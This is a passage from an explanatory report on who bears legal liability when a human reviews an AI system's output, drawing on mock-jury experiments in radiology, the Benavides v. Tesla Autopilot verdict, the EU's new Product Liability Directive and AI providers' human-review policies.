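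If the reviewer lacked control, Silva Urdaneta would have a court ask who controlled the relevant conditions, rather than automatically transfer liability to the deployer or the provider. If the trust set the pace, that points towards the trust's liability. If the software company concealed that its tool ignored recent illness, that points towards the company's. The patient would still have to prove causation, if necessary through the loss of a chance. Silva Urdaneta also thinks courts could use the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act to help decide what reasonable care requires, without treating every breach as negligence.

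Her second condition conflicts with the UKJT's approach. Silva Urdaneta holds that a reviewer who does not understand the system has less control and so less fault, whereas the UKJT considers a professional who uses a tool without understanding it more likely to be negligent. Which view is fairer depends on who chose the tool. A solicitor who decides to use a chatbot can learn how it works or do without it. A hospital doctor whose employer has built the tool into the prescribing screen may be unable to do either. If a court ignored this difference, it would give employers little reason to train their staff.

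The proposal would not have cleared Vasquez, who could see the road and reach the brake. But it would also have required a court to examine Uber's decisions to put only one person in the car, disable the car's original emergency braking and leave most recordings of its operators unwatched.

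## How jurors judge a person who checked the AI

In the United States, a jury usually decides whether a doctor took enough care. Few negligence cases about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers give ordinary adults a short written case and ask how they would decide it. In these experiments, people tend to judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting a correct AI warning than for making the same mistake without AI.

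### A warning that the radiologist rejected

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues published one of these experiments in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist being sued over a missed diagnosis. Some participants read about a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and the others about a cancer.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case, which differed only in what they said about AI. Participants then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the results in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

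| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its warnings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

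When the AI gave a correct warning, participants sided against the radiologist more often than when there was no AI, by about 17 points in the brain-bleed case and 13 in the cancer case. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, participants did not clearly blame the radiologist less, since the difference from having no AI was small enough to be due to chance.

Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case, by 16 points when the AI had missed the bleed and by 24 when it had found it. In the cancer case, the differences were seven and six points. With about 136 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

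In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is "magic" and always right, so hearing about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it. Hindsight may also influence jurors. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors can see an abnormality once someone points it out, and then find it hard to forgive a specialist for missing it. A correct AI warning makes this worse for the radiologist, because the AI pointed out the abnormality before the patient was harmed.

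The 50 percent figure is a weaker excuse than it sounds. If half of the AI's warnings are false, a radiologist who sees one should assume an even chance of a bleed before looking at the scan, which is a strong reason to look carefully.

An AI can be accurate by other measures even when half of its warnings are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the AI correctly classifies 95 percent of the patients with a bleed and 95 percent of those without. It will give about 48 true warnings and 48 false ones. The patient's lawyer can correctly call the AI 95 percent accurate, and the radiologist's lawyer can correctly say that half of its warnings are false. The experiment suggests that the figure jurors hear may sway them.

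### Reading the scan twice

The same team tested a change to the radiologist's routine in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the experiment's case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke and has a CT scan to rule out a brain bleed before treatment with t-PA, a drug that can make a bleed worse. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient receives t-PA and suffers permanent brain damage.

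The researchers randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the second, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same conclusion both times. With the single read, 75 percent of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 53 percent (74 of 140) with the double read. Given the sample size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

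The 75 percent is close to the 73 percent in the earlier brain-bleed experiment, so the team roughly reproduced its own result. The 53 percent is close to the earlier figure for a radiologist without AI. No other team appears to have repeated either experiment.

The researchers did not test why the double read helped. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may be rewarding a deliberate process, while a single read may look like deference to the AI. Deference fits this case poorly as an explanation, because the radiologist had rejected the AI's warning. Participants may instead have taken the first read as proof that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion.

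A radiologist can receive less blame without making fewer errors. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, and the radiologist who received less blame had missed the bleed twice. The researchers only presume that reading a scan before seeing the AI's result improves accuracy.

Double reading also takes time, as Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 head scans a year. Radiologists must first read all of them without the AI, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will flag. At three minutes each, this takes 500 hours and costs $120,000 at $240 an hour. If the hospital faces one $1 million claim a year over a rejected warning, lowering its chance of losing by 22 percentage points saves $220,000 on average. The hospital therefore saves a net $100,000 a year on average, even if the extra reading catches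 no bleeds.

Real trials could turn out differently. The participants read a short description online and heard no expert witnesses. They received a brief definition of a radiologist's duty of care, but not a judge's full instructions. They had only one person to blame, whereas a real patient might also sue the hospital and the software company. Both experiments were about radiology, where jurors can look at the image afterwards, so the results may not apply to a loan officer or a claims reviewer.

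The participants also decided alone, and deliberation could make the effect larger or smaller. Suppose a court picks 12 jurors at random from people like those in the brain-bleed experiment. The chance that at least seven of them initially favour the patient is about 56 percent if the radiologist didn't use AI and about 92 percent if the radiologist rejected a correct AI warning. If the initial majority usually prevails, a moderate change in individual opinion could cause a large change in verdicts. But most malpractice claims settle before trial, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, so the effect may appear mainly in what the two sides expect a jury to do.

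### Doctors who follow the AI's advice

Earlier research found that following AI advice can protect a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer to 2,000 American adults. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

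| What the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Unusual dose | 5.09 | 3.87 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose. Participants rated a doctor who followed unusual AI advice slightly higher than one who rejected it and gave the standard dose, although some legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would deter doctors from following such advice because courts favour standard care.

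*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults surveyed in 2023. The overall pattern was the same, but the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points this time. The difference may have been smaller because attitudes to AI had changed since the first survey in 2020, or because the two groups of participants differed in other ways.

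They also surveyed 248 doctors in Germany, where court-appointed medical experts strongly influence malpractice cases. When the AI recommended the standard dose, these doctors rated a colleague who accepted the advice 6.03 and one who rejected it 5.31. Laypeople's belief that AI is magic can't be the whole explanation if doctors also judge a colleague more harshly for rejecting its advice.

Neither chemotherapy experiment included a doctor without AI, so they can't show whether agreeing with the AI protects doctors or disagreeing with it harms them. The *NEJM AI* experiment did include one, and its results mainly suggest that disagreeing harms doctors.

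### The reviewer's reason to defer

Whether the reviewer and the AI are each right or wrong affects who could be liable.

| AI output | Reviewer's decision | Result | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The patient gets proper care | Normally nobody |
| Right | Wrong | The reviewer rejects a correct output and the patient is harmed | Mainly the reviewer and their employer, with the AI's output as evidence against them |
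| Wrong | Right | The reviewer corrects the AI's error | Normally nobody |
| Wrong | Wrong | The error reaches the patient | The reviewer and their employer, and possibly the provider |

The AI provider has its best defence when the reviewer rejected a correct output. When the reviewer and the AI were both wrong, the patient can argue that the AI contributed to the harm, but the reviewer is still exposed to liability. In the *NEJM AI* experiment, at least half of the participants blamed the radiologist when the AI had made the same mistake and participants did not know its error rate. A reviewer who corrects the AI's error gets no legal benefit from doing so, because an unharmed patient has no reason to sue.

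The reviewer has to decide without knowing whether the AI is right. Suppose the AI warns of a bleed and the radiologist is fairly sure there isn't one. If the radiologist wrongly reports a clear scan, the stored warning will be powerful evidence for the patient. If the radiologist wrongly reports a possible bleed, the patient will probably have more tests and never sue. Deferring to the AI is therefore safer for the radiologist, though not always for the patient. In the stroke case, a false report of a bleed could stop the patient from getting t-PA when it would have helped.

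Baird describes the incentive in Penn State's account: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The result for patients is anxiety and unnecessary follow-up. A doctor interviewed about AI in psychiatry for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* had a similar worry, asking, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

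If the AI reports a clear scan and the radiologist suspects a bleed, reporting the bleed is again legally safer. Fear of lawsuits should therefore increase false alarms more than missed diagnoses. This fits the small chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, in which keeping the AI's results on file clearly increased only the unnecessary scans. Some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

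An insurer's reviewer faces different legal risks. If the software recommends paying for the stroke patient's rehabilitation and the reviewer refuses, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the rejected recommendation. If the software recommends refusal and the reviewer approves the treatment, the patient has no reason to sue. Fear of a jury should therefore make the reviewer less willing to refuse treatment that the software supports, but it gives the reviewer no reason to follow a recommendation to refuse. Pressure to follow such a recommendation is more likely to come from the employer.

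A company can weaken the reviewer's incentive to defer to the AI by offering a third choice, such as sending cases where they disagree to a colleague who has seen neither answer. This takes less work than reading every case twice, and the colleague may catch the mistake. But nobody appears to have tested whether jurors would treat it as favourably as a double read.

### Blame shared between people, machines and companies

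When a person and a machine both fail, the person may take some of the blame the machine would otherwise have received. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), participants judged crashes in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. If the main driver made a mistake and the backup driver failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

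When a machine was the main driver, its average blame rating was 68 with another machine as backup and 57 with a human as backup, although it had done the same thing in both cases. This suggests that a human backup can reduce the maker's share of the blame even when the human doesn't prevent the crash. Awad and colleagues therefore feared that jury verdicts would put too little pressure on makers to fix faulty systems. The effect did not appear in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Real jurors do sometimes blame both the maker and a careless driver, as a Florida jury did in a 2025 verdict against Tesla.

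Other experiments on automated driving have had different results. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

Bank employees may also attract more blame when they work with AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not learn which member had caused it. They held the human employee more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. They did so even when asked to imagine being that employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief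 that AI has less autonomy than a person. They did not register their plans in advance, which makes the results less certain, but the experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond medicine.

Some jurors may want to blame the AI itself, which the law does not allow. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 Americans cases such as one in which an AI system leaked a confidential manuscript. About 36 percent of participants put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that offered the AI.

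One participant initially assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. With the AI excluded, the participant raised the victim's share to 25 percent and the user's to 45 percent, and cut the company's to 30 percent. Another participant who started with the same figures moved the AI's whole share to the company. If the victim had lost $100,000 and comparative fault applied, the victim would recover $75,000 under the first participant's division and $90,000 under the second's.

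In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. Many of these participants had scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 judgments the victim or the user received more than proportional scaling would explain. The users in these cases were not professional reviewers, but a reviewer could receive a machine's share of the blame in the same way.

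## Product liability: when the maker can point to the human, and when it cannot

A strict product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether its maker was careless. The maker of an AI system, usually the provider, typically argues that the product only advises or assists and that a trained person was responsible for checking its output.

Suppose the patient in the warfarin example lives in an American state whose courts treat software as a product. The software company will point out that her doctor approved the dose. How much that helps the company depends on what she says was wrong with the tool.

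### How the reviewer counts in a design case

American courts use two main tests for a design defect, and Florida uses both, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

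The doctor's check can help the software company under the risk-utility test, because an error that the doctor catches does no harm. But it helps only as far as doctors really catch errors. Take the earlier figures in dollars, with 0.5 percent of doses wrong and an average cost of $10,000 for each one that reaches a patient. The company could have made the tool ask about recent illness before raising a dose, which would have prevented half of the errors and cost 50 cents of staff time per recommendation. If nobody checked the doses, the question would save $25 per recommendation. If doctors catch a share c of the errors, it saves

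$25 × (1 − c)

If doctors catch 30 percent of the errors, the question saves $17.50 and costs 50 cents, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. The doctor's check would justify leaving it out only if doctors caught more than 98 percent of the errors, and a company that has never measured how many they catch can hardly show that.

A better screen for the reviewer is also an alternative design. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved far fewer unsafe requests when they had a more informative screen. A claimant could cite this result to argue that the maker chose a screen on which people were likely to miss errors.

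Under the consumer-expectations test, the maker's own advertising matters. A company that promises doctors they can stop calculating doses will struggle to argue that everyone expected them to keep calculating them.

Makers have to allow for foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, though Florida's courts have refused to hold them responsible for "every possible, creative misuse". Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that some Tesla owners wedged an orange or a water bottle into the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checked for their hands. This misuse is deliberate, but a maker can foresee it once customers start recommending it to each other. A claimant has a much easier case when a reviewer gradually stops paying attention, because researchers documented automation bias decades ago.

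### Warnings, and the doctor who receives them

A product can also be defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate. "Always check the result" is a weak warning for the warfarin tool, because the doctor needs to know that the tool ignores recent illness to catch this error. However, a maker does not have to warn about obvious dangers. The claimant must also show that a better warning would have made a difference, which it would not have if the doctor already knew about this limitation.

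American makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices have an additional defence, the learned-intermediary doctrine. It lets the maker warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risks for that patient. In *Felix v. Hoffmann-LaRoche* (1989), a woman took the acne drug Accutane during pregnancy and her baby died of severe birth defects. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the maker because it had clearly warned doctors of the danger and her own doctor knew of it.

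This doctrine comes closer than any other in American product law to accepting the maker's argument in full. It would suit an AI tool that doctors use to treat patients, although courts have hardly tested it there. If the software company had told doctors plainly that the tool ignored recent illness, it would have a good defense against a claim that it should have warned the patient. But the doctrine protects a maker only if the warning to the doctor was adequate. Because it mainly concerns warnings, it would not normally defeat a claim that the tool should have asked about recent illness. It also would not naturally extend to a claims clerk or a car owner, who has no comparable training.

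There is an older dispute about whether a good warning can excuse a dangerous design. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law, let sellers assume that people would read and obey a warning, and treated a product that was safe when the warning was followed as not defective. Under its 1998 successor on product liability, however, a maker must design a risk out of a product if it reasonably can, and a warning that leaves much of the risk in place is not a substitute.

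The Texas Supreme Court applied the newer rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tire to a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tire exploded. A prominent label on the tire warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The mechanic still won, because the maker could have used a stronger design that its competitors had already adopted. The court recognised that people sometimes miss or forget warnings, and a safer tire protects them even when they do. The same reasoning applies when a manual instructs doctors to ask about illness but the software could have included the question. Not every state follows the newer rule, so a maker with a strong warning may do better in some courts than in others.

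### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the fullest American test of these arguments so far. Tesla's Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, while the driver was a human on the loop who had to watch the road and take over when necessary.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what happened. On Card Sound Road, which is unlit and two-lane for most of its length, Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. McGee was on a call with an airline to book a flight when he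 dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. On the far side, Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tesla detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut down 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed a visual alert. At 62 miles per hour, a car travels about 150 feet in that time. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple, killing Benavides Leon and severely injuring Angulo.

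McGee admitted his part at once, telling the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds at his speed, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. He knew it was his job to react to stop signs, but he also testified that he had expected the car to stop by itself rather than hit a parked car.

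### What the plaintiffs blamed Tesla for

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo settled with McGee separately and sued Tesla. They did not deny that McGee was inattentive, according to WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants. They argued that Tesla had built a system that allowed inattention and then advertised it in a way that encouraged inattention.

The plaintiffs first argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that road. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but the software let McGee turn it on. Tesla could have enforced the road restriction with geofencing, which uses a car's location to switch a feature off.

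They also argued that Tesla monitored drivers badly. The car checked whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, which they can do while looking at the floor. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the journey that ended in the crash, and he was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. One of the plaintiffs' experts testified that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.

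At trial the plaintiffs also argued that the car should have braked for a hazard it had detected, even one outside its lane. They called Tesla's warnings inadequate and pointed to its marketing. The name "Autopilot" suggests more than the system could do. A Tesla commercial said of a car driving itself that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, and he did not think claims by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had influenced his purchase. But he had probably watched other videos, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel.

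Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to end the case before trial. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but left the design and warning claims to the jury. She wrote that McGee's behaviour did not automatically clear Tesla, "particularly given McGee's testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision" (quoted in EVMagz).

### A third of the fault and most of the bill

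On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's family at $59 million and Angulo's own losses at $70 million. It also awarded punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) and Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) give the main figures.

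| Part of the award | Jury's figure | What Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

McGee's inattention therefore reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million, or $1.29 million for each percentage point of fault assigned to him. It did not reduce the punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle the case for $60 million.

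The result depended on who was hurt. In most fatal Autopilot crashes the victim was the driver, and in most American states a driver who was 67 percent to blame would collect nothing, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing wrong. Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Patients, loan applicants and pedestrians are usually in Benavides Leon's position, because someone else was supposed to supervise the system. Makers should be wary of relying on verdicts from cases in which the careless supervisor was also the person suing.

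### The arguments on appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

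In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the driver, McGee, alone caused the crash because he sped through a stop sign with his foot on the accelerator while looking for his phone. His hands had been on the wheel for at least 20 seconds, so in Tesla's view he was driving the car himself. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that he might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot.

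Tesla also argued that the car was not defective by the standards of its time. Under Florida law, juries must judge a product by what makers knew when they built it. More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019. Only one, a Cadillac, used geofencing, and Tesla considered it a different kind of product because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Only four models used a camera to monitor the driver. Automatic brakes responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, because braking for objects beside the road could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. According to Tesla, no car in the world would have stopped in time.

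This last argument is stronger against the claim about braking than against the claim about monitoring. Tesla already counted strikeouts and locked drivers out, so a longer lockout would have required a different setting rather than a new invention. The same is partly true of the road limits, since at least one competitor had implemented them. Causation is a harder problem for the plaintiffs. They must persuade the appeals court that a jury could reasonably find that McGee reached for his phone because he trusted the car, even though he was overriding part of the system at the time. Their best evidence is his testimony that he expected the car to stop.

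The two sides disagree about warnings along the same lines. The Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, argues that everyone knows a driver must watch the road, so there was nothing to warn McGee about. That is fair for ordinary driving, but McGee misunderstood how the car would behave while he looked away, and that may not be obvious to a driver who has seen it steer itself for 100 miles.

Tesla's supporters also warn that the verdict will discourage safety features. The plaintiffs claimed that geofencing was needed only in cars with Autopilot, so Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by leaving Autopilot out. That concern is serious if the feature saves lives overall. But a feature that changes how people behave also creates a risk, which the maker is well placed to measure. Tesla's records showed that the driver had ignored the warnings 23 times.

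The punitive award is the largest sum at stake. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that punitive damages make little sense in a case that the plaintiffs tried only on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Tesla's side relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case because Tesla had met industry standards and repeatedly warned drivers.

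Even if Tesla loses on that point, the court could reduce the award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million in punitive damages. Tesla's side would apply it only to Tesla's $42.57 million share, which would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million and the total bill to about $170 million. It also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio here, which would bring the total to about $85 million. The Chamber objects that, on Bloom's reading, a defendant 1 percent at fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages.

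The dispute matters to any maker that relies on a human supervisor because, if Tesla is right, the supervisor's carelessness reduces punitive as well as compensatory damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla on this, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems failed in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

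### Europe's new directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, makes it harder for makers to avoid liability by blaming the human in the loop. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

The new directive resolves a long-running dispute by listing software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or runs in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

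The directive's recitals address two of Tesla's arguments almost directly. Under them, misuse is foreseeable if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine user loses concentration, and warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can restrict this defence. The defence would be little use to a company that had ignored automation bias.

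### When missing oversight becomes evidence of a defect

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 makes this easier in several situations. For example, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

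The human-oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act looks like such a rule, because its stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose that after August 2028, when the duty starts to apply to medical devices, a company sells hospitals an AI tool that reads brain scans. The tool performs poorly on blurred scans but displays no warning about this. It shows "no bleed" for a blurred scan, a radiologist accepts the result, and the patient suffers brain damage. If the patient shows that the tool did not meet Article 14's requirement to let radiologists understand its limits, she would not have to explain how the algorithm failed.

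She still has to prove that the defect caused her injury. The court will presume that it did if her injury is typical of that kind of defect, as a missed bleed on a blurred scan seems to be. But if the tool's only defect was a missing override button and the radiologist had never wanted to override the tool, the maker could argue that the button would have changed nothing.

The presumption applies to failings in the product, not in the hospital. If the tool complied with Article 14 but the hospital gave radiologists ten seconds per scan, the hospital may have broken its own duties as a deployer. That would not give the patient a presumption against the maker, though she could still argue that the maker should have expected radiologists to be rushed. Compliance with Article 14 is useful evidence for the maker but doesn't guarantee that a court will find the tool safe.

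### The reviewer's mistake does not reduce the maker's debt

Under Article 13 of the directive, the maker's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. A radiologist who carelessly accepts a defective tool's output is such a third party, so the maker cannot reduce its liability to the patient by pointing to the radiologist's carelessness.

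Suppose the patient's loss is €1 million and a court considers the hospital 80 percent responsible and the maker 20 percent. In an American state that limits each defendant to its own share, the court would order the maker to pay the equivalent of €200,000. Under the directive, the maker owes the patient the whole €1 million, and a contract can't take away the patient's claim. The maker can then try to recover €800,000 from the hospital under national law, but it bears the risk that the hospital can't or won't pay.

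Applied to the jury's figures in *Benavides*, the same rule would have made Tesla liable for all $129 million in compensation, with a right to pursue McGee for his $86 million. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, however, so the total would still have been far below $243 million. (European courts also tend to award much less for pain and grief.)

Article 13, however, lets courts reduce or even refuse compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom they are responsible, was partly to blame. If McGee had been the one injured, a maker could have used his inattention against him. A maker can therefore still blame the human supervisor when that person is also the victim, as with a driver or a patient who uses a health app at home.

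A maker can also argue that its product was not defective and that the reviewer's mistake was the only cause. Article 13 applies only after the claimant has established a defect that contributed to the harm. In Europe, the reviewer therefore matters mostly in deciding whether the product was safe enough. A tool is less likely to be found defective if it supports its reviewer well and its maker can prove this with test results.

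### Harms that the directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim. Someone whose loan a bank wrongly refuses has suffered a purely financial loss, so they would have to rely on data protection, discrimination or national liability law, even if the scoring software was defective.

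The stroke patient's case is less clear. If the refusal of rehabilitation leaves her unable to walk properly, she has a bodily injury. But the software only recommended that the insurer not pay for the treatment, and its maker would argue that this is too remote a cause of her injury. No court has yet decided whether that argument succeeds under the new rules.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap. It was meant to help people who claimed that somebody's fault had led an AI system to harm them, including in ways that product liability does not cover. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

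The withdrawn text would have done little for people whose case had gone through a human reviewer. Its recitals excluded harm that followed from a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice, on the grounds that such harm is no harder to trace than harm from any other human mistake. Experiments on automation bias suggest that it is harder to trace. If clinicians can't tell when an AI has led them to abandon a correct diagnosis, an injured patient is unlikely to be able to tell either.

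### Britain's older statute

The United Kingdom still applies its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products but defines a product as goods or electricity. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that pure software mostly falls outside the Act, while software inside a physical product can make that product defective. The warfarin patient in England would therefore probably have no strict-liability claim over a tool her doctor used through a website, but she might have one if the same program had controlled a faulty infusion pump. Without a strict-liability claim, she would have to sue in negligence. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, began reviewing product liability in 2025.

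### A German ruling on answers that users could have checked

In June 2026, a German court rejected a similar defence from Google in a case about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's search results. Google had argued that it was not responsible for what a summary stated because users could check it for themselves.

The ruling concerns published statements rather than defective products, so it does not decide what a maker owes to someone injured by its software. In a case about a false statement, the harm comes from readers believing it. The person it describes cannot control whether readers look any further, and may never learn who they were. Telling readers to check also does little to correct a confident answer at the top of the page, because a summary is meant to save them from reading the sources. Makers of AI tools for professionals can argue that their position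 is different because a trained reviewer has a duty to check. That argument is weaker if they sell the tool on the promise that checking will take almost no time.

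## Contracts, insurance and records

A provider can use its contract to require deployers to have a person check the AI's output, rather than wait for a court to decide that they should have. Deployers then owe the provider that review, in addition to whatever they owe their patients, customers or employees.

### What providers require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The sensitive areas include insurance, credit, employment and medicine. The 2025 version had "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person, so it seems to apply to an AI agent that sends a refusal letter after someone else has made the decision. OpenAI does not specify what the reviewer must know, read or be able to change,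 so an insurer whose employee clicked "approve" on every refusal could argue that it had complied.

Anthropic asks for more in its *Usage Policy*. A qualified person "must meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before the customer acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one. The customer must also tell the person affected that it used AI. An earlier update limited the review requirement to outputs that reach consumers, but the current list of high-risk uses includes decisions on insurance coverage, prior authorization and medical necessity, so it would cover the refusal in the stroke patient's case.

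An insurer may skip the review when the decision wholly favours the patient, such as approving care that a clinician has ordered. A partial approval still needs review. The exemption makes sense if a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a wrongful approval.

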